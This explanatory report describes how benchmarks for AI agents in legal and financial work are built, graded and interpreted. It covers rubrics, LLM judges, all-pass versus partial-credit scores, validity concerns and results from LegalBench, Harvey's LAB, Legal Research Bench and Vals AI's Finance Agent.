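# Testing AI Agents on Professional Work in Law, Finance and Biology: What the Benchmarks Measure and How Reliable Their Scores Are

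## What a professional-work benchmark is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's output. Until recently, benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, resembled exams, with short questions and short answers checked against a key. Testers now also give these systems professional work, such as reviewing the contracts of a company that is up for sale, valuing a business from its public filings, or analyzing data from a biology experiment. The system tested on such work is usually an *agent*, an AI model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as search, file reading and code. Some benchmark builders offer the scores to firms as a guide to which work they can delegate.

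### From exam questions to assignments

Early legal tests were short because most models of the time could read only a few pages at once. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) collects 162 tasks from 36 data sources. Only seven call for free text, and in the rest the model chooses among fixed answers. A typical item states that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods and that the common law governs services and real estate. Alice then agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50, and the model has to pick the law that applies. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that they left out long documents and every question on which reasonable lawyers might differ. They also tested each step of legal reasoning separately, although a lawyer writing a memo has to apply all the steps to one set of facts.

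*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, November 2023) contains 10,231 questions about listed American companies. Each comes with a *reference answer*, which is the answer treated as correct, and the passage that proves it. For example, the reference answer for Boeing's cost of goods sold in fiscal 2022 is $63,078 million. Templates generated more than three quarters of the questions. The set was meant as a minimum standard, but the models of 2023 fell well short of it. GPT-4-Turbo, using a search system over the filings, gave a wrong answer or none to 81% of a sample of 150 questions.

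Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, stayed closer to daily practice by basing the tasks in BigLaw Bench on time entries, the records lawyers keep to bill clients. Its staff wrote a separate list of requirements for each task. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) defines the score as the share of a lawyer-quality product that the model completes. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61% and Harvey's own system 74%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (2024). By May 2025, Google (2025) was advertising a score of 85.02% for its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports 60% for general-purpose models of the GPT-4o generation and 90% for those of the GPT-5 generation. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures because Harvey wrote the tasks, graded the answers and keeps most of the set private. However,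 a rise of that size in about eighteen months fits what happened elsewhere.

The 90% on BigLaw Bench measures performance on a limited set of tasks, not on nine tenths of a lawyer's job. Harvey built the core of the benchmark from tasks that need no multi-part or agentic workflow, and wrote at the launch that its list fell far short of everything lawyers do for clients. The score leaves little room for improvement on that test, and the same is true of LegalBench. On the October 2026 *LegalBench* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models and publishes the rankings, the top three models score 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30%, and eighteen models score above 86%. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, scores 80.46%. Vals AI calls the test "largely saturated". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found more generally that models now reach the ceiling within months on tests meant to stay hard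 for years.

One response was to write harder questions. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has 1,100 open-ended questions in law and finance, contributed by 182 professionals, with 19,356 grading requirements. On the hardest questions, the best models of November 2025 scored 0.39 out of 1 in finance and 0.37 in law. The harder questions gave models room to improve again, but they are still conversations, designed so that a model can answer by reasoning alone. The model doesn't have to find the right document in a folder of forty or produce a memo that could go to a client. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) classes both LegalBench and Harvey's own BigLaw Bench as tests of short-horizon reasoning, and introduces a newer test built around whole assignments.

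### One task from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer wants to buy all the shares of Marlow Pumps, and its law firm has to find out whether the purchase would cause problems under any of Marlow's contracts. The firm would give this job to an associate, a junior lawyer who works for a partner, while a benchmark gives it to an agent.

The *instruction*, worded as the partner would write it, is to read the three contracts in the folder and draft a memo on what the sale puts at risk and what has to happen before closing. The *files* are a supply contract with Marlow's largest customer, the lease on its factory and a software licence. The supply contract lets the customer end it within 60 days of a change of owner. The lease forbids assignment without the landlord's consent, and a definition twenty pages later counts a sale of the tenant's shares as an assignment. The sale therefore needs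 the landlord's consent, even though the tenant will still be Marlow. The sale doesn't affect the software licence.

A model cannot open a folder by itself. In a test, it works inside a *harness*, the software that gives it instructions and tools, limits its time or steps, and handles files. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together. Even a small change to the tools can move a score. When Akyürek and colleagues turned on web search for the hard legal questions of PRBench, the score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 0.352 to 0.398, while that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.297 to 0.255. These scores come from single runs, so the exact sizes of the changes deserve little weight.

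The agent reads, searches, drafts and submits a *finished document*, here the memo. Most graders look only at this document, not at the steps the agent took to produce it.

A lawyer has written a *rubric*, the list of requirements for this one task. Each item is a *criterion*, which a grader marks as met or not met. Akyürek and colleagues say a criterion should cover a single point, be plainly true or false of the document, and contain all the information the grader needs. "The memo handles the lease well" fails on all three counts, while "The memo states that the landlord must consent before the share sale closes" meets them. Suppose the Marlow rubric has ten criteria like the second one.

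Someone then has to apply the criteria to each answer. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 413 questions with an average of 9.4 criteria each, so testing thirteen models requires about 50,000 verdicts, far more than any team of attorneys will deliver for each new set of models. Most benchmarks therefore use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the document and decides whether it meets each criterion. The judge can give a *false pass*, marking a criterion as met when it is not, or a *false fail*, marking a criterion as unmet when it is met.

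Testers can turn the verdicts into a score in several ways. Suppose the lawyer gives the criterion on the landlord's consent three points and the other nine criteria one point each, for a total of twelve. Memo A summarises the lease accurately but never mentions the consent. Memo B mentions the consent but omits the customer's 60-day period. Both memos meet every other criterion.

| Measure | Memo A (no landlord's consent) | Memo B (no 60-day period) |
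|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 90% | 90% |
| Partial credit by weight | 75% | 92% |
| Partial credit with the consent as a dealbreaker | 0% | 92% |
| All-pass | 0 | 0 |

The *criterion-pass rate* is the share of criteria met, averaged over all the tasks in a benchmark. The *all-pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. *Partial credit* is any score that rises with the number or weight of the criteria met. Some schemes also subtract points for faults. The BigLaw Bench formula subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides the result by the positive points available, so a two-point penalty for an invented clause would lower Memo B's score from 11/12 to 9/12, or 75%. A *dealbreaker* is a criterion whose failure sets the score of the whole answer to zero. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* combines dealbreakers with partial credit.

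Memo A therefore scores either 90% or zero, depending on the measure, even though the facts about the memo are the same. Zero is the better description if the buyer relies on the memo to close the deal and the landlord then objects. Memo B would also fail a client, but a partner who knows the supply contract could fix it in a minute. Choosing a measure means guessing who will read the work next. An all-pass score is also meaningful only with a rubric like that of Legal Research Bench, whose criteria its attorneys judged "individually necessary and jointly sufficient" for a correct answer. PRBench rubrics include optional extras worth one to three points, so an all-pass rule would fail good answers that lacked only one of these extras.

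Real results also show a wide gap between the rubric credit a model earns and the share of questions it gets completely right. On Legal Research Bench, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available rubric weight but got 42.9% of the questions completely right.

Once the Marlow folder and its rubric are on the internet, a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's memo will then reflect memory as much as skill. Testers therefore keep a *held-out set* of tasks that they don't publish. Drozdov and colleagues released five of their questions with the harness and withheld the other 408.

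### Reliability and validity

A score can be bad evidence in two quite different ways. *Reliability* is whether it stays the same when someone repeats the test or regrades the work. *Validity* is whether it measures what people take it to measure, here fitness for professional work. (Drozdov and colleagues use "reliability" for something else, the dependability of the agent.)

Anthropic's guide gives an example of a score that is reliable but not valid. In a test of customer-service agents, Claude Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking. It found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, and the scoring rule counted this as a failure. Regrading the attempt under the same rule would always give the same verdict, even though that verdict is wrong as a measure of service to the customer.

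The Marlow task could fail in the opposite way, by being realistic but producing an unreliable score. Even if practising lawyers agree that it is just what they give to associates, the rubric might say that the memo must "adequately explain" the lease risk. An LLM judge may then pass a memo one day and fail the identical memo the next, because the rubric doesn't define what counts as adequate. Anthropic warns that vague rubrics have this effect. The agent adds more variation, since a model given the same folder twice will not write the same memo. This noise also reduces validity, because a score that varies at random cannot measure much. More runs and sharper criteria can fix the score because the task still matches the job, but repeating the flight-booking task would not make it match.

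Validity is harder to establish. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined what they measured, chose tasks and scored answers, which undermine the claims built on them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that validity belongs to a conclusion drawn from a score, not to the test. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. Even the modest inference that a model will do about as well on new tasks of the same kind depends on assumptions, and they give three that are sufficient. The test data must be independent of the model, which is the purpose of a held-out set; the items must be independent draws from one population;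 and there must be enough items.

Professional benchmarks are weakest on the sampling condition. None of them draws its tasks at random from a law firm's work. PRBench's contributors were told to avoid mechanical problems, and Legal Research Bench includes only questions objective enough for attorneys to agree on the answer. An all-pass rate of 43% therefore does not estimate the share of a firm's research that an agent would get right. The true share could be higher, because much daily work is routine, or lower, because the benchmark leaves out strategy and judgment under uncertainty.

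### From a score to a decision

Several steps separate a benchmark score from a decision to use an agent. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes four things that people often confuse: a model's answers on a benchmark, the output of a product that contains the model, the work after human review, and the consequences once an organisation relies on it. Good evidence about each does not automatically add up to good evidence about the whole chain. One study might test a bare model on questions with the legal text supplied, and another might test lawyer-reviewed memos from a product with live search. Both studies of "legal work" can be sound, yet the benchmark result does not support the result about reviewed memos. Reynolds gives a real example of a gap in the evidence. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported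 statements) because of how the tools were built, but a later evaluation measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

If a firm is considering giving an agent its next three contracts, the evidence it needs from a benchmark depends on whether a lawyer will check the agent's memo. If nobody will, a second run and a second grader must produce about the same score, and experienced lawyers must agree with the judge's verdicts. The tested tasks and harness must resemble the firm's own. The remaining failures must be rare enough, and their consequences small enough, for the firm and its client to bear. If a lawyer will check the memo, the firm can tolerate more failures, but it also needs evidence that a reviewer given Memo A would notice the missing consent in less time than it takes to read the lease.

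## How legal agent benchmarks are built and what they find

The Marlow assignment follows the pattern of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which the company released in May 2026. The first version has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice and more than 75,000 criteria, about sixty per task. Legal Research Bench, which Vals AI published later that year, tests a different part of legal work. It gives agents a question but no files, so they have to find the law themselves. In the first published results, the best model fully completed 7.1% of the tasks on LAB and 42.9% on Legal Research Bench. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what an agent had to do to complete a task.

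### Real assignments, invented files

Grupen and colleagues built LAB's assignments from matters that practising lawyers had handled in each of the 24 areas. A matter is everything a firm does for one client on one deal or dispute. The researchers broke each matter into the jobs an associate would normally get, and experts wrote the criteria. The instructions average fifty words and state what the partner needs, but not how the work should look or which files are relevant. The agent has only the files for that matter, some of which are irrelevant to the question.

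The deals and documents are synthetic. Client files are confidential, and writing thousands of replacements by hand would be slow, so Julio Pereyra, who led the task design, developed a pipeline that generates scenarios and documents. Pereyra and Grupen (2026), in *LAB*, explain how Harvey did this for a later extension, which contains 266 matters at an invented law firm called Calderwood & Harkness. Each matter begins as a specification of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) that names the client and the type of project and lists the facts the tasks will depend on, such as a two-year non-compete clause or a lawsuit that ended in a settlement. The pipeline turns the specification into 10 to 200 documents and records which document contains each fact.

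This method gives the graders a list of right answers, which real files don't come with. A reviewer can also check a page or two of facts far more easily than a folder of two hundred documents. But generated files may contain problems that nobody planted. An agent that finds one gets no credit for it, and if a document contradicts the rubric, no agent can pass. According to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Harvey has removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its private set of 120 test tasks and replaced a source document that did not match its task. LAB uses all-pass grading, so one unsolvable criterion makes a task impossible to pass. If the 17 criteria were each in a different task, a perfect agent could have scored no more than 86%.

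Another way to get known answers is to use concluded cases. *A Benchmark for Long-Horizon Reasoning with Dispute Resolution* takes legal research tasks from real disputes and then alters individual facts to see how a model's answer changes. A model that has only memorized the case would tend to give the original answer even after the facts are altered.

### The Crestview memo

In one LAB task, a buyer is acquiring all of Crestview Software Solutions, an invented company, for $458 million. The partner wants to know how the change of owner will affect Crestview's contracts. Many commercial contracts, like Marlow's supply contract, have a change-of-control clause, which gives the other side new rights when the company's owner changes. The agent works in a virtual data room, the online folder in which a seller opens its records to the buyer's lawyers. It holds eight material contracts, meaning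 ones important enough to affect the deal, and other papers that may or may not be relevant, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The agent has to find the clauses, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

The designers planted nine legal issues in these documents. The rubric has 57 criteria, four to nine for each issue, covering the facts, the severity of the risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. An agent can therefore find a clause, describe it correctly and still fail, for instance by rating a serious risk as minor.

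Some of the criteria that Grupen and colleagues describe are simple. The memo has to report that the Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive after a change of control, which takes one careful reading of one contract. Other criteria depend on the whole folder. The memo has to calculate the total financial exposure, put all the consents and waivers on one timeline, and reconcile the agreements' inconsistent definitions of a change of control. If one contract defines it as any sale of more than half the shares, and another only as a change in the majority of the board, an agent could summarise both accurately without noticing that the deal triggers only one of the clauses. The total exposure is also hard to get right, because an agent that overlooks even one contract will get it wrong.

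A severity rating is partly a matter of opinion. Two partners might rate the same clause differently, but the rubric has only one answer. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) points out that Harvey, a dominant vendor of legal AI, made these choices about what good legal work looks like, in consultation with its research partners. The contributors Harvey thanks include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models LAB ranks. LawNext does not think this makes the benchmark unreliable. Harvey has published the code and some of the tasks, so outsiders can at least dispute individual criteria, though it is unclear whether many will. LawNext cites the blogger Houfu Ang, who argues that legal software projects of this kind almost never attract outside contributors who stay.

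### The first scores

Harvey ran its first tests on a private set of tasks with the same mix of work as the public one. It graded each attempt several times, with judges from different model families, and averaged the results. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports all-pass rates of 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.8% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the private set already had its present 120 tasks, Opus 4.7 completed eight or nine of them and Sonnet 4.6 six or seven. A different 120 tasks could easily have changed the order at the top, but it is very unlikely that any of these models would have completed most of them.

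Opus 4.7 was also the slowest and most expensive, at about 22 minutes and $50.90 per task, which works out to roughly $717 for each fully successful task. A firm would also have to pay a lawyer to find the complete drafts, because the agent submits every draft as finished work and only seven in every hundred are complete.

Newer models have scored higher. On 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's version of the test with 27.08%, but that version uses a modified harness, so this score is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

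### Frozen negotiations

In most of the original tasks, the agent produces a document for a partner. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, June 2026) added 500 tasks based on the work of a company's own lawyers, who spend much of their time on contracts with suppliers and customers. Each task gives the agent the papers from one point in a negotiation. The agent has to produce the next document, such as a first draft, a reply to the other side's changes or a note that passes a decision up to someone senior.

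In one example, the other side has returned a services agreement with new changes after several rounds of negotiation. It wants larger credits when the service falls short, the right to terminate after a single bad month, a 50% fee for early termination, and disputes arbitrated in Wilmington under Delaware law. The agent has the earlier versions, emails recording what each side has conceded, and the company's playbook, which lists the positions its lawyers may accept and those they must refer to someone more senior.

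To respond correctly, the agent should accept the general cap on indemnities, where the parties have already converged, and keep bargaining over the service credits, which are within its authority. It should refuse termination after one month and refer the governing law to a human. It must then draft a fourth version of the contract for the other side and a separate list of open issues for its own side. The rubric also covers changes that the agent should leave alone, so an agent can't pass by objecting to everything. This task improves on the Crestview task because it also tests whether the agent recognises the limits of its authority.

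However, no one responds to the fourth version. Grupen and colleagues say they test each stage separately and state the next step in the agent's instruction. A lawyer in a live negotiation has to work out the next step, and may decide to walk away.

Harvey has published some results on a private set of 50 contract tasks in a post about Tenet, a model Harvey trained. Tenet had the best score, two percentage points (one task out of 50) above the model Harvey built it from.

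### Thousands of documents

The July extension tests agents on large collections of documents. Before a large acquisition, teams of lawyers carry out due diligence, searching the target company's records for anything that might lower the price or stop the deal. *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) describes synthetic data rooms loosely modelled on real deals. One is for Sentinel Cloud Security, an invented company whose sale resembles Google's $32 billion purchase of the security firm Wiz in industry, size and type of acquisition. This data room contains more than 3,500 documents and about 45 million tokens, or roughly 34 million words.

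The planted problems differ in how much an agent must read to find them. Some are visible in a single contract, such as a key customer's right to terminate. Missing documents are harder to notice. A keyword search won't reveal, for example, that nothing in the data room proves the company owns or leases one of its main offices. Other problems require the agent to read several documents together. Only by combining legal memos with technical specifications can it discover that Sentinel takes a risky view of open-source licences that might oblige it to share its own code.

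An agent cannot hold 45 million tokens in context at once, so it has to search, take notes and discard most of what it reads. Pereyra argues that it loses details that matter only in combination. He adds that current models tend to stop once they find the relevant passage, which works well in a large codebase but badly in due diligence. The results are consistent with this explanation. According to Harvey, no model or off-the-shelf agent that it tested as a baseline met more than 43.8% of the criteria. On the ordinary LAB tasks in November, the leading model met 96.3%. Harvey had a commercial interest in low baseline scores on the diligence tasks, because it published them alongside a better score for a system that it had trained for the purpose.

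The tests on the invented law firm had similar results. The 250 tasks draw on 9,288 files, and a typical task might ask for every past matter with a certain feature. Pereyra and Grupen found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 met only about half of the criteria. The models mostly reasoned correctly about what they found but stopped searching too early. Both models' all-pass rates fell to zero as the number of required items rose.

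### Questions about the law itself

A lawyer working with files like LAB's also needs to know what the law says about them, and Legal Research Bench tests whether an agent can find this out. Fifteen practising attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed its 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. They invented the facts so that a model could not recall a published answer, and wrote the reference answers without AI help beyond light copyediting. Where the law may change, the question gives a date and the agent has to answer as of that date.

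In one published question, a Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company buys them for $85,000 each and leases them to the haulier for 60 months. Four months after delivery, both refrigeration units fail. The manufacturer agrees to repair them under its warranty, then goes bankrupt. The lease contains no warranty from the finance company and requires the haulier to pay whatever happens. The haulier has stopped paying. The agent must say whether the haulier may withhold payment and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects. To do so, it must find Virginia's version of the Uniform Commercial Code's article on leases, work out which of its rules apply to a lessor that only supplies the money, and apply them to these facts. The rubric has twelve criteria.

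The harness gives the agent general web search and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The agent can also open web pages, store what it has read and query it later. It has up to three hours per question, but 95% of attempts finish within about 50 minutes.

Legal Research Bench also has a *source check*, which fails an answer that meets all the criteria if any web address it cites is invalid or leads to something other than the authority it names. On the trailer question, Drozdov and colleagues report that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, made 174 tool calls and satisfied all twelve criteria but failed because it cited no authority. Without the source check, its answer would have passed even though a lawyer could not verify it. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all genuine, but failed because it missed one criterion. Grok 4.3 never opened the case-law database and earned 76%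 of the available weight. Five other models gave fully correct answers.

Across the benchmark, 27.2% of answers met every criterion and passed the source check, while 4.3% met every criterion but failed the check. About one in seven of the answers that met every criterion therefore had a bad citation. The check doesn't establish that a genuine case supports the sentence that cites it, so catching that kind of error depends on the rubric.

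### What goes wrong in legal research

Claude Opus 4.8 led with the 42.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 40.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 38.5%. The weakest of the thirteen models reached 12.6%. Opus 4.8 was right on 52 questions that GPT-5.5 got wrong, and GPT-5.5 on 39 that Opus 4.8 got wrong, a difference that could be chance. (An LLM judge gave the verdicts, after the team had compared it with attorneys.)

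Drozdov and colleagues then had each model answer in one go without tools. The all-pass rate of Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and the average fell by 22.5 points. The worst model with tools did better than the best model without them. Citations could explain part of the drop, since a model without web access has to produce web addresses from memory. But the share of rubric weight that Opus 4.8 earned also fell, from 85.4% to 63.0%, so its answers lost legal substance too.

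Once a model has tools, using them more does not seem to help. Opus 4.8 took an average of 11.7 turns per question, the fewest of any model, while Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 and got 15.5% right. Opus 4.8 cost $2.97 per question and GPT-5.5 cost $7.34. In the recorded attempts, the stronger agents spent more of their effort reading and verifying what they had found, while weaker ones often searched again.

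Most of the failures involved substantive legal points. In 29.5% of the answers, or about 41% of all failures, the model missed at least one criterion with the top weight of three points, which is reserved for matters such as the central legal conclusion. The other 59% or so of failures involved only criteria worth one or two points. Even these criteria usually require a particular statute, controlling case or interpretation, and a client could lose money over a mistake on any of them.

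Agents had an average all-pass rate of 20.4% on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, compared with 29.9% on the rest. These include conflicts between courts, comparisons between states and cases where two bodies of law apply at once. Every model did worse on these questions, and the difference remained after Drozdov and colleagues accounted for the number of criteria and sources. The rate for questions about whether a rule is still good law was near the average, at 28.7%, which is a little surprising because lawyers often worry about models citing outdated law. Results also varied by field, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law.

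The agents also write too much. The attorneys' reference answers average 536 words, while GPT-5.5 used about 990 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 2,320. Much of the extra text goes through uncontested points one by one or repeats background the question doesn't call for. A lawyer checking a Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer for a missing exception has to read about four times as much text as in a reference answer.

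### Closed files and open law

Each benchmark would test a different part of the Marlow assignment. LAB tests whether an agent notices that a definition twenty pages after the assignment clause makes a share sale count as an assignment. It is less suited to testing whether the agent can find out when the landlord may lawfully refuse consent, because the agent has no internet access and the answer may not be in the folder. Legal Research Bench could include that question, but it would state the lease terms in a paragraph, so the agent would not have to find them.

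Legal Research Bench and LAB also differ in what the agent submits. On Legal Research Bench, it submits an answer with citations, and a reader could follow the reasoning in any format. LAB requires a document that someone else will use, so the rubric can include the memo's layout, its deadlines or the changes marked in a contract. This makes LAB closer to an associate's daily work, but it also adds more choices on which Harvey's preferences may differ from a firm's.

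The scores of 7.1% for reviewing files and 42.9% for research can't be compared directly. The best models in the two rounds were different, and a LAB task has about six times as many criteria on average, with failure on any one failing the whole task. A memo for the Marlow partner must combine the facts from the lease with the law on consent. As Reynolds argued about chains of evidence, good results on file review and research separately would not show that an agent can combine them.

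### Clients who leave things out

Both American benchmarks give the agent a clear request, but clients are often less clear. Two benchmarks of Chinese law handle unclear requests better, although they test a model's direct answer to a prompt and don't require it to search through files.

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 850 questions with about 12,500 rubric items, based on court judgments, consultation records and cases from law firms. In 750 of the questions, the model analyses a case. In another 60, a client tells a vague or emotional story that leaves out decisive facts, and the model earns credit by asking about them. For example, a client may say that he was defrauded when the crime that fits the facts is illegal fundraising. In the last 40, the model drafts a court document from a client's disorganised account, which may include wrong legal terms and unreasonable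 demands.

GPT-5.2 had the best overall score, 69.67% with partial credit. That average gives the 40 drafting questions 30% of the weight and the 750 case analyses 50%, so drafting affects it more than the number of questions would suggest. The separate scores are more useful. No model earned more than 54% of the points for citing the right statutes, and several cited laws that China has repealed. Models generally did worse when drafting for the plaintiff than for the defendant. Shi and colleagues attribute this to "blind compliance," in which a model asked to sue drafts the claim without noticing that the client has no right to bring it or has chosen the wrong court.

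*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines criteria that experts wrote for each question with six dimensions shared by all the questions, such as legal accuracy and completeness, to show where a model is weak. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 85.99% for clarity and structure but only 37.75% for legal accuracy. The benchmark has 649 questions, 473 from real requests for legal advice and 176 in the style of China's judicial examination. Each of its 12,337 criteria covers a single point and has a value from −10 to 10. Negative criteria describe errors, and an answer that contains one loses points, as under the BigLaw Bench formula.

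One published question asks who gets paid first from the sale of a car subject to a mortgage, a pledge and a repairer's lien. An answer that puts the repairer behind the others earns no points for the order and also loses points for misleading the reader. LAB, as Grupen and colleagues describe it, has no such deduction.

Kimi K2.6 came first with 75.21%, but the differences between the top three models were too small to be meaningful. It scored 81.59% on the examination questions and 72.84% on the requests for advice, and most of the other strong models showed a similar gap. The requests for advice are messier, and they are harder even for a model that knows the law. Chen and colleagues also report that no model exceeded 51.3% on a "hard subset" of 117 questions, but they chose those questions because every model scored below 75% on them, so the low scores partly reflect how the subset was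 selected.

### The work that remains untested

Yes-or-no criteria work only when experts agree on the answer, and much of what clients pay lawyers for has no such answer. Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that Legal Research Bench leaves out strategy, judgment under uncertainty, client counselling, negotiation, and drafting choices with no single correct answer. The other benchmarks test only parts of this work.

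PLawBench comes closest to testing client counselling, because the model has to ask about what the client left out. But a lawyer also has to explain unwelcome risks to a real client, find out how much risk the client can bear, and sometimes advise against a deal the client badly wants. LAB's contract tasks cover only one move in a negotiation, and no opponent responds to it. Redline Bench, a test from the company Crosby that Harvey used for Tenet, does run over alternating turns, and the model is scored on the marked-up contracts it produces.

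Legal agent benchmarks mostly leave out strategy. A rubric can require a memo to recommend getting the landlord's consent before closing. It is harder to write a rubric for when to approach the landlord, because the choice between going now and risking a leak or waiting and risking a delay depends on the people involved and on what else the client wants from the deal.

Due diligence also continues after the first memo. Pereyra describes how a first review of the data room leads to further requests for documents, interviews with people at the target company and new negotiations. The LAB task ends with the first draft, so an agent never has to decide whom to call about the missing lease.

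## How finance agent benchmarks are built and what they find

The buyer of Marlow Pumps also has to decide what the company is worth. An analyst would look at the prices of similar companies, adjust Marlow's accounts to make the comparison fair, forecast its cash flows and put everything into a spreadsheet that colleagues can check and change. Two competent analysts can reach different numbers by choosing different sources, periods or definitions, so having a number as the result doesn't necessarily make finance easier to grade than law. Some benchmarks try to avoid this problem by including only questions with a single right answer, while others grade the steps or files behind the answer.

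### From looking up figures to analysing them

Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark belongs to the first group. The agent researches public companies, mainly in the reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) describes the earlier version, which had 537 questions written with help from Stanford researchers, a large international bank and industry experts. One question asks how much Netflix's purchases of its own shares changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. The agent has to find two annual reports, add up three months of purchases from each and compare the totals. Purchases fell 78.7%, from 5,477,608 shares to 1,165,827, and the reference answer is 79%. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score on this version, 64.37%.

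Finance Agent v2, which replaced it, has 927 questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment-banking analyst. Vals AI removed the categories that consisted mostly of looking things up. Most answers now require information from several filings, often from footnotes. The agent can search the web and SEC filings, open pages and query what it has saved. Version 2 adds a calculator and a tool for past share prices. The agent has two hours per question. Vals AI also tightened the rounding tolerances, so some answers that passed under v1.1 would now fail. Each model takes the test three times, and three judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) grade the answers.

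Only 27 of the questions are public. Vals AI keeps 450 private for its published scores and licenses the other 450, which have the same mix of categories and difficulty. A developer that buys the licensed set can't memorise the test answers from it, but can train a model on very similar questions.

### The scoring rule

Under v1.1, a judge compared each final answer with the reference answer. In v2, every question has several weighted criteria, and some of them are dealbreakers. Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, and let sᵢ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The two scores are then:

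- Partial credit = D × (Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ), where D is 1 if the answer meets every dealbreaker and 0 otherwise.
- All-pass = 1 if every sᵢ is 1, and 0 otherwise.

One sample question asks for the difference between Home Depot and Lowe's in days of inventory, a measure of how long goods sit in stock before they sell. Suppose the rubric has 10 points, with weights invented for this example: four for the difference, which is a dealbreaker, two for each company's own figure, one for the formula, and one for a comment on what the difference means. An answer that lacks only the comment gets 90% partial credit (1 × 9/10) and an all-pass score of 0. An answer with everything right except the final subtraction meets criteria worth 6 points, but it gets no partial credit (0 × 6/10) because it fails the dealbreaker.

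In June 2026, Vals AI reported that all-pass rates in finance were consistently 11 to 13 points lower than partial-credit scores, compared with a difference of more than 40 points on Legal Research Bench. A dealbreaker error produces a zero under both measures, so the gap in finance comes only from answers that passed the dealbreakers but missed something else. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that agents are more thorough in finance.

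The gap also gives a rough idea of how the agents failed. The leading model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had 57.86% partial credit, and the best all-pass rate was just under 46%. If both figures belong to the same model, incomplete answers contributed about 12 points. If those answers earned 75% of the credit on average, they made up 16% of all answers, and the other 38% scored zero. If they earned 50% on average, the shares would be 24% and 30%. In both cases, most of the model's failures scored zero, so a reviewer would have to do more than add a sentence to fix them.

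### Results by type of question

The overall score hides large differences between the nine categories. The table gives a shortened sample question for each category and the best score any model achieved in June 2026.

| Category | Sample question | Best partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Did Rapid7's results match its earlier forecasts? | above 70% |
| General quantitative | How do Home Depot and Lowe's differ in days of inventory? | above 70% |
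| General qualitative | How do Walmart, Costco and Target prioritise their spending? | above 70% |
| Disclosure analysis | How did Boeing's segment reporting change over three years? | mid-60s |
| Market analysis | How did Sun Communities' shares react to the sale of its marinas? | mid-60s |
| Adjustments | How does Honeywell's operating income reconcile with its segment profit? | 45–50% |
| Comparables | Which big US banks hold the most capital above their required minimum? | 45–50% |
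| Precedents | How expensive were recent takeovers of industrial distributors, relative to earnings? | low 20s |
| Financial modelling | Could Ralph Lauren justify buying Capri in a distressed sale? | low 20s |

No model led in every category. Agents did worst on the last two categories, which are the closest to what the buyer of Marlow needs. Precedents are the prices paid in earlier takeovers. To compare them, an agent has to find each deal's documents and put the target companies' earnings on the same basis. That basis differs between industries. For example, an oil company's exploration costs are usually added back. An error in any of these steps changes the ranking.

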